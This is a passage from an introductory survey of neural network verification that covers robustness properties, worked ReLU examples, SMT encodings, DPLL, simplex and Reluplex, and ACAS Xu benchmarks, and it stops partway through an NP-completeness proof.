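# Introduction to Neural Network Verification: Encodings, Bounds and Complete Methods

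## The verification question and a small worked network

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically. Given a trained network and a precisely stated property, the goal is either to prove that the property holds for every input in a given set or to find an input in that set for which it fails. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the first method, for simple networks with one hidden layer, to 2001, and networks of any real interest could be verified only from around 2017. Since 2020, research groups have compared their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

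The property to be verified nearly always describes only part of the network's correct behavior. For a program that computes factorials, one can prove that it does exactly what the mathematical definition requires. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write such a definition for an image classifier, since nobody can say mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat. People can instead write narrower conditions that any acceptable classifier should meet, such as giving the same answer when the picture gets slightly brighter.

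### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A feed-forward network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and sends the results through an activation function. The commonest activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The value z that enters it is the neuron's pre-activation. When z is positive the neuron is active and passes z on unchanged; when z is negative the neuron is inactive and passes on 0. With weight matrices W1 and W2 and lists of constants b1 and b2, a network with one hidden layer computes

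f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2.

Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers, x1 and x2, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The last two terms together equal x2, whatever its sign, and the first adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger.

A specification, or property, consists of a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs for those inputs must satisfy. One of Albarghouthi's examples comes from an aircraft collision-avoidance network that scores each possible manoeuvre. The precondition is that the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while one's own is fast, and the postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. An input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition is a counterexample, and one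 counterexample is enough to refute the property.

Most published work concerns local robustness. Suppose the network correctly classifies an input x0, say a handwritten 7, and we choose a radius ε. The precondition admits every input that differs from x0 by at most ε in each coordinate, and the postcondition is that the label remains 7. The admitted inputs form the ℓ∞ ball around x0, because the ℓ∞ distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate. This ball is a box, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that it is popular because linear inequalities describe it. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the box has 784 dimensions. It contains slightly brighter and slightly darker versions of the 7, as well as every speckled version in which each pixel changes by its own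 amount within the limit. The property is called local because it covers only inputs near x0, not every 7.

### One question in two forms

It helps to reduce the postcondition to a single number, the margin, which is computed from the outputs and is positive exactly when the postcondition holds. For robustness, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. Bunel and colleagues show that any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" also has a margin. The margin of an inequality c · y > b, where y is the list of outputs, is c · y − b. The margin of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins, and for "or" it is the larger. Since max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v, small ReLU networks can compute these operations, and one can append them to the original network as extra layers. Verifying any such property then means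 checking that a network's single output is positive on a given set of inputs.

We can now restate the question as a search for an input in the set with a margin of zero or less. VNN-COMP uses this form. Its specification files describe counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that no input fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

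One can also treat verification as a minimisation problem, finding the smallest margin on the input set and checking whether it is positive. The two forms are equivalent because a ReLU network is a continuous function and the input set is closed and bounded, so some input attains the smallest margin. If the margin there is positive, it is positive everywhere on the set. If it is zero or negative, that input is a counterexample. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, and Bunel and colleagues note that finding its exact value is unnecessary. When the minimum is positive, though, its value also measures by how much the property holds.

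Here, a margin of exactly zero counts as a violation. This is a convention, and some papers use the opposite one. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) treats zero as satisfactory.

### What a verifier may answer

A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not, so even a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

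The literature does not use "sound" and "complete" uniformly. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if it is right whenever it answers "holds", and they treat the correctness of "violated" as part of completeness. Boetius and colleagues require a sound algorithm's proofs to be valid and its counterexamples to be genuine. The difference matters little in practice, because anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once (leaving aside rounding errors in borderline cases). There is no such quick check for a claim that a property holds.

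The VNN-COMP rules reflect this asymmetry. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce the violating input. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses would need more than fifteen correct answers for every wrong one to end with a positive score.

There are two common reasons for a verifier to return "unknown". A complete verifier may run out of time, or the method may be too imprecise. Many methods compute only a lower bound on the smallest margin, a number that the margin provably cannot go below. A bound of 0.2 proves the property. A bound of −1.5 is compatible with a true minimum of −1 or 0.5, so a method with no tighter bound cannot decide whether the property holds.

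### Why tests and failed attacks leave the question open

The usual way to find out how a network behaves is to run it on many inputs. These runs cannot cover even a box around a single picture, because the box contains infinitely many inputs and the output at one does not determine the output at the next. Bollig's notes include a second network with the same shape as the one that computes the maximum, but with weights such as 0.33 and −0.1. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), from which most people would guess that it approximates the maximum.

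The network does not compute the maximum when both inputs are negative, which is a quarter of the plane. All three weights in the output layer are positive and the final constant is 0.07, so no input can bring the output below 0.07. For example, at (−5, −5) the output is 0.07, but the maximum is −5. This argument is a small example of verification because it uses the weights to establish a bound that holds for infinitely many inputs.

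Adversarial attacks search harder than random tests. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the box and repeatedly steps in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Finding a counterexample settles the question, but if PGD finds none, one may still exist where no descent path led. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built networks with such hidden counterexamples. They trained 26 small models to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, along with AutoAttack, a suite that combines several attack strategies, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack missed.

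On two of the models, Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the planted inputs lay from the nearest correctly classified input they could find. The distances averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, in boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. These tiny pockets of misclassified inputs were planted deliberately, so the benchmark does not estimate how often ordinary training produces them. It does show that a strong attack can find nothing even when a counterexample exists.

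### A network small enough to solve by hand

Let x1 and x2 be two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let the network have two hidden neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)

The input set is a square, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. We first study the margin m = 2.5 − a1 − a2, and the property is that m is positive on the whole square. We can read this as local robustness. Suppose a classifier gives one label the constant score 2.5 and the other the score a1 + a2. At the origin the scores are 2.5 and 0, so the classifier picks the first label, and the property is that it picks the same label everywhere in the square.

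Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2 on the square, so each can be positive or negative. A ReLU whose pre-activation can take either sign is called unstable. An activation pattern labels each ReLU as active or inactive, so the two ReLUs here have four patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant zero, and the network is linear.

When both neurons are active, z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, so x1 is at least −x2 and at least x2. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, and these inputs form the right-hand one. In this triangle, a1 + a2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, so m = 2.5 − 2·x1. This falls as x1 grows and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at the edge x1 = 1. The other three patterns can be worked out the same way. The table also lists a second quantity, g = a1 + a2 − x1.

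| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Triangle | m | Smallest m | g | Smallest g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, where x1 = 1 | x1 | 0, at (0, 0) |
| active | inactive | top | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) | x2 | 0, at (0, 0) |
| inactive | active | bottom | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) | −x2 | 0, at (0, 0) |
| inactive | inactive | left | 2.5 | 2.5, everywhere | −x1 | 0, at (0, 0) |

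The smallest value of m over the whole square is the smallest of the four, 0.5, so the property holds. If we replace the constant 2.5 with 1.5, every value of m drops by 1, the minimum becomes −0.5, and the property is false. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample: both pre-activations equal 1, both neurons output 1, and the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Testing would also have worked here, since about one random input in seven violates the altered property.

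One can also ask how large a disturbance the altered network tolerates. In a box of radius r around the origin, a1 + a2 is at most 2r, so the margin stays positive as long as r is below 0.75. Liu and colleagues list this largest tolerable disturbance as a separate kind of result that some algorithms return instead of a plain verdict.

The quantity g is harder to test. In the four triangles it equals x1, x2, −x2 and −x1, so it is always the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Its minimum is therefore 0, reached only at the origin, where the four triangles meet. The property "g is positive" is false, but it has exactly one counterexample in the square, and random sampling hits that point with probability zero. Checking the corners would have found the minimum of m, but it misses the minimum of g, which equals 1, its largest value, at all four corners.

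The hand calculation generalises. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a region bounded by linear inequalities, and minimising the margin over that region is a linear program, as *E-Globe* (2026) sets out for ReLU networks in general. Solvers handle linear programs routinely. Solving the program for every pattern and keeping the smallest result therefore gives a complete verifier for any ReLU network and any property with a margin of this kind.

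A network with U unstable neurons has up to 2^U patterns, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the worst case for any exact method that distinguishes the pieces of each ReLU. A hundred unstable neurons can produce about 10^30 patterns, and solving one linear program for each, at a billion per second, would take about forty trillion years. Many patterns may not occur for any input, but even counting the regions that do exist is #P-complete for a single hidden layer, according to *Hyperlyve* (2026), and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. The verification problem itself is NP-complete, so any one method is unlikely to be fast on every network.

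Only unstable neurons count towards U, and their number depends on both the input set and the network. If we shrink the square to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, neither z1 nor z2 can be negative. Both neurons are then stable, and a single pattern covers the whole set, with m = 2.5 − 2·x1. In a larger network, proving a neuron stable halves the worst-case number of patterns.

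## How introductory texts order the subject

Solving a linear program for every activation pattern works on small networks, but most other methods are designed to avoid solving all of them. The introductory texts teach different ways of doing this. Three are long enough to learn the subject from: Albarghouthi's book, the monograph that Liu and colleagues published in final form in 2021, and Bollig's lecture notes. They overlap less than their titles suggest, and one text can present an algorithm as logic while another presents it as optimisation.

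### Formulas in one half, sets in the other

Albarghouthi writes for senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students who may be new to both deep learning and verification. He first describes networks as graphs, in which each node performs one operation and passes its result along the edges, and then introduces a language for writing properties. The rest of the book works through the graph node by node, attaching a formula to each node in one half and a set of possible values in the other.

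Albarghouthi calls the half on formulas constraint-based verification. It translates the network and the property into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Albarghouthi builds such a solver in steps, starting with DPLL, which searches over the true-or-false choices, and then DPLL modulo theories, which adds arithmetic. He follows these with the simplex algorithm for linear inequalities and Reluplex, a version of simplex that handles ReLUs directly. He prefers SMT solvers to narrower tools because ordinary code surrounds most networks. For example, verifying a program that prepares text for a network requires reasoning about strings, which an SMT solver can combine with arithmetic.

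The half on sets explains how to run a network on infinitely many inputs at once. Three chapters introduce increasingly expressive shapes for representing these sets. Intervals give each neuron a range, zonotopes are symmetric shapes that also record how neurons vary together, and polyhedra are regions bounded by any linear inequalities.

This half ends with training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a measure of error, on a set of examples. Albarghouthi replaces each example's loss with an upper bound on the loss over a box around the example, computed with intervals. Gradient descent can lower this bound because the interval calculation is differentiable almost everywhere. This does not work for his polyhedra, because gradient descent cannot differentiate through the linear-programming solver that computes their bounds. Training with interval bounds also makes networks easier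 to verify, which helps because intervals can be too coarse to prove a property that a network satisfies.

Albarghouthi calls the two halves disjoint, meaning that a reader can go straight from the opening chapters to the half on sets. He also notes that the literature calls constraint-based methods "complete" and abstraction-based methods "approximate". In fact, methods that use formulas and methods that use sets can both be complete or incomplete, depending on whether they approximate. Linear arithmetic cannot express the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, so Albarghouthi covers the curve with boxes. For any input between 0 and 1, for example, his formula allows every output between 0.5 and 0.73. The formula may have solutions that match nothing the network does, so a constraint-based method that uses it is incomplete. Liu and colleagues describe ExactReach, which propagates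 sets through a ReLU network without approximation and is complete.

### Eighteen algorithms in five classes

Liu and colleagues organise their monograph around five classes of algorithm, built from three basic techniques. Reachability computes the set of possible outputs, optimisation treats the network as a constraint in a minimisation or maximisation problem, and search looks through cases for a counterexample. Search is usually combined with one of the other two. Optimisation can be primal, working on the problem as stated, or dual, working on a related problem whose candidate solutions each give a valid bound on the original.

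| Class | Algorithms | What they do | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | ExactReach, Ai2, MaxSens | Compute the output set layer by layer | ExactReach only |
| Primal optimisation | NSVerify, MIPVerify, ILP | Encode the network as linear constraints, in the first two with integer variables | NSVerify and MIPVerify |
| Dual optimisation | Duality, ConvDual, Certify | Bound the output through a relaxed dual problem | None |
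| Search and reachability | ReluVal, Neurify, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip, DLV | Search the inputs or hidden layers, using approximate output sets | Not in general |
| Search and optimisation | Sherlock, BaB, Planet, Reluplex | Search input regions or activation patterns, solving optimisation problems along the way | Planet and Reluplex; Sherlock is not, and the teaching version of BaB can return "unknown" |

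The monograph has no separate class for logic. Albarghouthi's chapters on logic end with Reluplex, which the monograph places under search and optimisation, alongside Planet, a method that uses a solver for true-or-false formulas to choose the activation pattern. Two of the monograph's three primal methods use mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Albarghouthi doesn't introduce MILPs until the closing notes to his chapter on encodings, where they are a way to represent "or" with a variable that is either 0 or 1. Both arrangements are defensible, since Reluplex looks for a satisfying assignment using an algorithm from linear programming.

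Each algorithm comes with a short program in Julia, which is the monograph's main attraction for a student. Liu and colleagues put readability ahead of speed and simplified some of the methods. The original Reluplex tries several times to repair a violated ReLU before splitting the problem into an active and an inactive case, whereas their version splits at once. Their version of Planet checks for contradictions only after fixing the state of every neuron, while the original also checks along the way.

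### What the teaching programs showed

Liu and colleagues offer the monograph as both a tutorial and a benchmark. One of their experiments compared methods for bounding individual neurons. On two networks with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, they computed an interval for every neuron with each method and divided its width by the width of the exact interval, which they obtained from a MILP solver.

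On the network for handwritten digits, with a brightness radius of 0.004, interval arithmetic gave the loosest bounds and took about a tenth of a millisecond. ConvDual gave the second-tightest bounds in 1.1 milliseconds. Planet's linear programs gave the tightest but took 30 seconds, about 27,000 times as long as ConvDual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two small networks are weak evidence for a general ranking, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from programming style alone.

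ConvDual produces the same bounds as Ai2 does when Ai2 propagates zonotopes. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who had classed ConvDual under dual optimisation and Ai2 under reachability, and they left the explanation for further work. Fast-Lin, which belongs to the search and reachability class, propagates bounds in the same way as ConvDual, so three of the five classes contain methods that produce the same bounds. The classification is a better guide to how researchers derived their algorithms than to how much the results differ.

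A larger experiment used 150 robustness properties, from three digit networks, 25 images and radii of 0.02 and 0.05, with a limit of 2,500 seconds per property. ExactReach, Planet, Reluplex and ReluVal finished none of them. Methods that recognised more of the true properties generally took longer, and average times at the two ends of the scale differed by several orders of magnitude. However, the comparison is uneven because the reachability methods had to show that the correct digit scored higher than all nine others, while the remaining methods had to show only that it scored higher than one.

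Liu and colleagues also tested an early aircraft collision-avoidance network, on an input region they had narrowed to make the proof easier. Reluplex, a complete method, proved the property in 2,911 seconds. ConvDual, an incomplete method, proved it in 0.00043 seconds, almost seven million times faster. NSVerify, MIPVerify and ExactReach were still running after 24 hours, and MaxSens wrongly reported a violation. ConvDual could easily have failed on a harder property, but trying it first would have added almost no time.

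### What any algorithm could decide

Bollig asks the more basic question of which networks and properties an algorithm can always give an answer for. His notes come from a course he taught in 2023/2024, and he states that he does not aim for the best algorithms. They offer little practical help to a reader who wants to run a verifier.

Bollig's specification language for feed-forward networks is based on linear real arithmetic, as are Albarghouthi's encodings. Bollig proves that this arithmetic is decidable, meaning that some algorithm gives a correct answer for every formula, but does not build a solver. The proof uses Büchi automata, finite machines that read infinite strings of symbols. An infinite string of digits can represent a real number, so an automaton can accept exactly the numbers that satisfy a constraint. One can then combine automata to match the formula, using intersection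 for "and", union for "or" and complement for "not". The formula has a solution exactly when the combined automaton accepts at least one string. Checking this takes time proportional to the automaton's size, which may be enormous.

The positive result does not carry over to recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item and feed their own state back in at each step. Bollig shows that their emptiness problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether it accepts any sequence. Albarghouthi avoids this difficulty by unrolling the network: for a sentence of n words, he lays out n copies of the loop one after another, which gives a network without loops. A proof about the unrolled network covers sequences of length n but not longer ones.

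Bollig's last chapter covers attention and transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. Neither of the older texts has a chapter on them.

### Gaps in each text

| Text | View taken | Methods covered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albarghouthi | Logic, then propagation of sets | SMT solving, simplex, Reluplex; intervals, zonotopes, polyhedra; training with intervals | No chapter on MILP, duality or branch and bound |
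| Liu and colleagues | Reachability, optimisation and search | Eighteen algorithms, most of them for ReLU networks, with teaching code and experiments | Recurrent networks, training, and rounding errors in the verifier, all of which they exclude |
| Bollig | Logic and automata | Decidability, recurrent networks, transformers | Efficient algorithms, which he does not attempt |

The gaps matter most to someone who reads only Albarghouthi and then opens a current tool. At VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the organisers run every entry on the same type of cloud hardware and compare speed and scalability. The networks come in a standard file format called ONNX and the properties in another called VNNLIB. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN use graphics processors to run linear bound propagation, which bounds the output by linear functions of the input. When the bound is too weak to settle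 the property, they use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

Albarghouthi's readers will recognise parts of this, having seen case splitting in Reluplex and linear bounds on a ReLU in the chapter on polyhedra. The method in that chapter, however, keeps every inequality and calls a linear-programming solver whenever it needs a numerical value. The restricted polyhedra that reduce the computation appear only in the chapter's closing notes, and an implementation for graphics processors appears in the notes to the following chapter.

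These readers lack a worked account of splitting and bounding together. Albarghouthi points towards one when he observes that abstraction can show which ReLUs are stable, and that each stable ReLU found this way removes an "or" from the formula. The idea connects the two halves of his book, but he mentions it only in the notes.

The monograph fills much of this gap. Liu and colleagues give branch and bound its own section, with a program that repeatedly halves an input box along its longest side. They also mention that one can view Reluplex and Planet as forms of branch and bound. It therefore makes sense to read the monograph after the book, as Albarghouthi suggests to readers who want a comprehensive survey.

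### A formula, a set, an objective

Between them, the texts present three views of verification, which differ in the object they work on. The margin m = 2.5 − a1 − a2 from the small network, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, can illustrate all three.

In the satisfiability view, the basic object is a formula that combines three conditions: both inputs lie in the square, z1, z2, a1 and a2 equal the values the network computes from them, and m ≤ 0. The property holds because no assignment of numbers satisfies all three.

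In the reachability view, the basic object is a set. Passing the whole square through the network produces the set of all margins from 0.5 to 2.5, and the property holds because they are all positive. In larger networks the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so a verifier computes a simpler set that contains it.

In the optimisation view, the basic object is an objective to minimise. Here the objective is the margin, minimised over the square with the network's equations as constraints. The minimum is 0.5, so the property holds.

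## Verification as satisfiability of a formula

Verification by satisfiability encodes the network and the property in one formula, which a general-purpose solver then checks. For a ReLU network the formula can describe the network exactly, so a solver that finishes has either proved the property or found a counterexample. The counterexample is part of a model, an assignment of numbers to the variables that makes the formula true. Albarghouthi notes that a satisfiable formula with rational coefficients always has a model with rational values, which a computer can store without rounding.

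Formulas are also easy to combine. To check that a house-price network never lowers its estimate when the floor area grows, one writes two copies of the network, gives the second a larger area, and asks the solver for an assignment that makes the second price lower. One can add a formula for ordinary code in the same way. The property format of VNN-COMP began as a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers, but its first version could not relate several networks. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can do this.

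The price of all this is running time, and most of the work on these solvers has gone into lowering it.

### Writing the network as a formula

The formulas belong to linear real arithmetic, whose basic statements are inequalities such as x + 3y ≤ 10. Albarghouthi credits Pulina and Tacchella with the first encoding of a neural network for verification, in 2010. His own encoding gives each node a formula that relates its inputs to its output, and each edge an equation that sets an input of one node equal to the output of the node before it.

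In the small network, the first neuron consists of a node that adds and a node that applies the ReLU. Let p1 and p2 be the inputs of the adding node and z1 its output, and let q1 and a1 be the input and output of the ReLU node. The node formulas are

z1 = p1 + p2

(q1 > 0 ⇒ a1 = q1) ∧ (q1 ≤ 0 ⇒ a1 = 0)

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". The edges add p1 = x1, p2 = x2 and q1 = z1. Without these equations the node formulas would describe a box of unconnected parts. Every node and every edge contributes one short formula, so the encoding grows only in proportion to the network.

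Substituting the edge equations, and treating the second neuron in the same way, gives the network formula N:

z1 = x1 + x2 ∧ z2 = x1 − x2

∧ (z1 > 0 ⇒ a1 = z1) ∧ (z1 ≤ 0 ⇒ a1 = 0)

∧ (z2 > 0 ⇒ a2 = z2) ∧ (z2 ≤ 0 ⇒ a2 = 0)

∧ m = 2.5 − a1 − a2

The precondition P is −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and the postcondition Q is m > 0. The property holds exactly when the verification condition

(P ∧ N) ⇒ Q

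is true for every assignment of numbers to the variables. Solvers search for a single assignment, so one gives them the negation instead. An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false, which makes the negation

P ∧ N ∧ m ≤ 0.

This formula has no model, so the property holds. If we replace 2.5 with 1.5, the formula has the model x1 = 1, x2 = 0, z1 = z2 = 1, a1 = a2 = 1 and m = −0.5. The values of x1 and x2 are the counterexample we found earlier by hand.

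Only the ReLUs make the formula hard to solve. The two implications for the first neuron mean that either z1 > 0 and a1 = z1, or z1 ≤ 0 and a1 = 0. Without any "or", the formula would be a list of linear inequalities, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

### Sound and complete encodings

Albarghouthi applies the words "sound" and "complete" to encodings as well as to verifiers. An encoding is sound if every run of the network is a model of the formula, and complete if every model is a run of the network. An unsound encoding leaves out some of the network's behaviour, which may include a counterexample, so the absence of a model does not prove that the property holds. An incomplete encoding admits behaviour that the network does not have, so a model may be a false alarm. The ReLU encoding above is both sound and complete.

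The sigmoid forces a choice between the two because linear arithmetic can only approximate it. One of the boxes in Albarghouthi's encoding, described earlier, allows any output from 0.5 to 0.73 for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to verify that a single sigmoid neuron's output stays below 0.7 for inputs between 0.1 and 0.5. This property is true, since the sigmoid is only about 0.62 at 0.5. But the box also allows an output of 0.72 at that input, so the formula is satisfiable and the solver reports a violation. Running the neuron on 0.5 shows that this violation isn't real, but doesn't prove the property.

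Cutting the box in two at 0.5 solves this case, because the left half then allows at most 0.63. More cuts make more properties provable but add more "or"s to the formula, and any finite number of boxes leaves some true properties unprovable.

Albarghouthi's example caps the output at 0.26 for every input up to −1, but the sigmoid of −1 is about 0.269, so the formula, read literally, excludes a small part of the true curve. To be sound, an implementation has to round the lower bounds down and the upper bounds up.

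### Separating the logic from the arithmetic

DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, decides whether a formula whose variables are only true or false is satisfiable. Its input is a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins variables and negated variables by "or". Tseitin's transformation puts any formula into this form by introducing a new variable for each subformula, so the formula's size grows only linearly.

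DPLL alternates between deduction and guessing. If a clause has only one entry left, that entry must be true, so DPLL sets it and simplifies the other clauses. This often leaves another clause with a single entry, so DPLL repeats the step. When no such clause remains, DPLL picks a variable, tries one value and continues. If that value leads to a contradiction, DPLL tries the other.

DPLL modulo theories extends DPLL to arithmetic. It replaces every distinct inequality with a true-or-false variable and runs DPLL on the result. It then passes the inequalities that DPLL chose to a theory solver, which only has to handle inequalities joined by "and". If the theory solver finds numbers that satisfy them all, the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the algorithm adds a clause that forbids this combination, and DPLL looks for another.

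On the small network with the constant 2.5, suppose DPLL first tries z1 > 0 and z2 > 0. Deduction then gives a1 = z1 and a2 = z2. The theory solver finds that a1 + a2 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, while m ≤ 0 requires the sum to be at least 2.5. The simplest version of the algorithm forbids the whole combination tried. A better one forbids only the part responsible for the contradiction, here a1 = z1 together with a2 = z2. Three more contradictions, corresponding to the other three rows of the table of triangles, eliminate the remaining possibilities and prove the property.

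Replacing inequalities with true-or-false variables discards every numerical relation between them, so DPLL may generate many combinations that are arithmetically impossible. In the worst case, DPLL calls the theory solver once for each activation pattern.

### Simplex as the theory solver

The usual theory solver for linear arithmetic is simplex, which George Dantzig developed in 1947 to find the best solution of a set of linear constraints. Verification can use any solution, so a reduced version of simplex is enough. This version represents each linear expression with a new variable. For example, the constraint a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5 becomes the equation s = a1 + a2 and the bound s ≥ 2.5. The variables on the left of the equations are called basic, and the others are called non-basic. Whenever a non-basic variable changes, the algorithm updates the basic variables to keep the equations true.

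Simplex starts with every variable at zero, where all the equations hold but some bounds may not. It picks a basic variable outside its bounds and moves it to the nearest bound by changing a non-basic variable that still has room to move. It then rewrites the equations to swap the roles of the two variables, a step called a pivot. Always taking the first eligible variable in a fixed order guarantees that the procedure ends.

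The case with both neurons active shows how simplex detects that no solution exists. The equations reduce to s = 2·x1. Simplex raises x1 to 1.25 so that s reaches its lower bound of 2.5, and the pivot rewrites the equation as x1 = s/2. But x1 is now above its upper bound of 1. Lowering it would require lowering s, the only other variable in the equation, and s is already at its lower bound. The equation and these bounds therefore prove that the case is impossible.

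### Reluplex: breaking ReLUs and repairing them

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) moved the ReLUs from the logical part of the solver into simplex. The algorithm first runs simplex on the linear constraints alone. If these have no solution, neither does the full problem. Otherwise, the algorithm checks whether each a equals ReLU(z). If one doesn't, it changes either a or z to make them match, then runs simplex again because the change may have pushed another variable out of its bounds.

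Repairs can loop, with each one undoing the last. The version in Albarghouthi's book therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU. When a ReLU's count exceeds a set limit, the algorithm splits the problem into a case where that neuron is active and a case where it is inactive, and starts again on each.

The version of the small network with the constant 1.5 needs no split. The solver has to find inputs in the square for which s = a1 + a2 is at least 1.5.

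| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | a1 | a2 | s | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is below 1.5 |
| Simplex raises a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | first ReLU |
| Repair raises z1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1; second ReLU |
| Simplex raises x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | second ReLU |
| Repair raises a2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

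After the first step, every linear constraint holds, but a1 is 1.5 while ReLU(z1) is 0. Raising z1 to 1.5 moves x1 outside the square, since z1 = x1 + x2. Simplex brings x1 back to 1 by raising x2, which keeps z1 at 1.5 and lowers z2 to 0.5. Only the second ReLU constraint is still violated, and raising a2 to 0.5 satisfies it. This gives the counterexample (1, 0.5), with a margin of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

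The sequence of steps depends on choices the algorithm leaves open. In the last step, the solver raised s to 2. It could instead have kept s at 1.5 and lowered a1 to 1, which would have violated the first ReLU constraint again.

With the constant 2.5, no sequence of repairs can succeed, so the solver has to split. Albarghouthi's version splits both neurons and refutes all four patterns. Adding the bounds a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2 beforehand reduces the four cases to three, because if the first neuron is inactive, s equals a2 and cannot reach 2.5, whether or not the second neuron is active. Katz and colleagues derive bounds of this kind during the search.

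### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, were meant to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each has five inputs, which describe the relative position, heading and speeds of the aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five outputs score the possible advice (no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

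A first experiment compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple properties, each about whether a single output could reach a given value, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five. Judging by its logs, Gurobi was fast as long as it did not have to split cases. The results support the central idea of Reluplex, but the sample is small and the properties are simple.

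The realistic properties took much longer. One is the property described earlier, that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2 hours and 40 minutes per network on average, and timed out on the other four. It was quicker to prove two properties about an intruder straight ahead, each on 42 networks, averaging about 11 minutes for one and 5 for the other. It also refuted a property about when a network may depart from its previous advice, after searching for about 11 hours.

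The depth of nested splits stayed well below 300, so the solver left many ReLUs unsplit on every path of the search. The ACAS Xu networks have been a standard test ever since and were among the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks.

### Why some formulas must be hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. The easier half shows that the problem lies in NP. Checking a guessed activation pattern means solving one linear program, which takes polynomial time.

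The other half turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. In Bollig's presentation, the network has one input r for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "X1 or X2 or X3" it computes

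1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. For a negated variable, 1 − r takes the place of r. Adding the results over all k clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input made of zeros and ones produces the output k.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and this opens a loophole. If every input is 0.5, the expression above equals 1 for any clause at all, including those with negated variables. The construction therefore adds a second output for each input:

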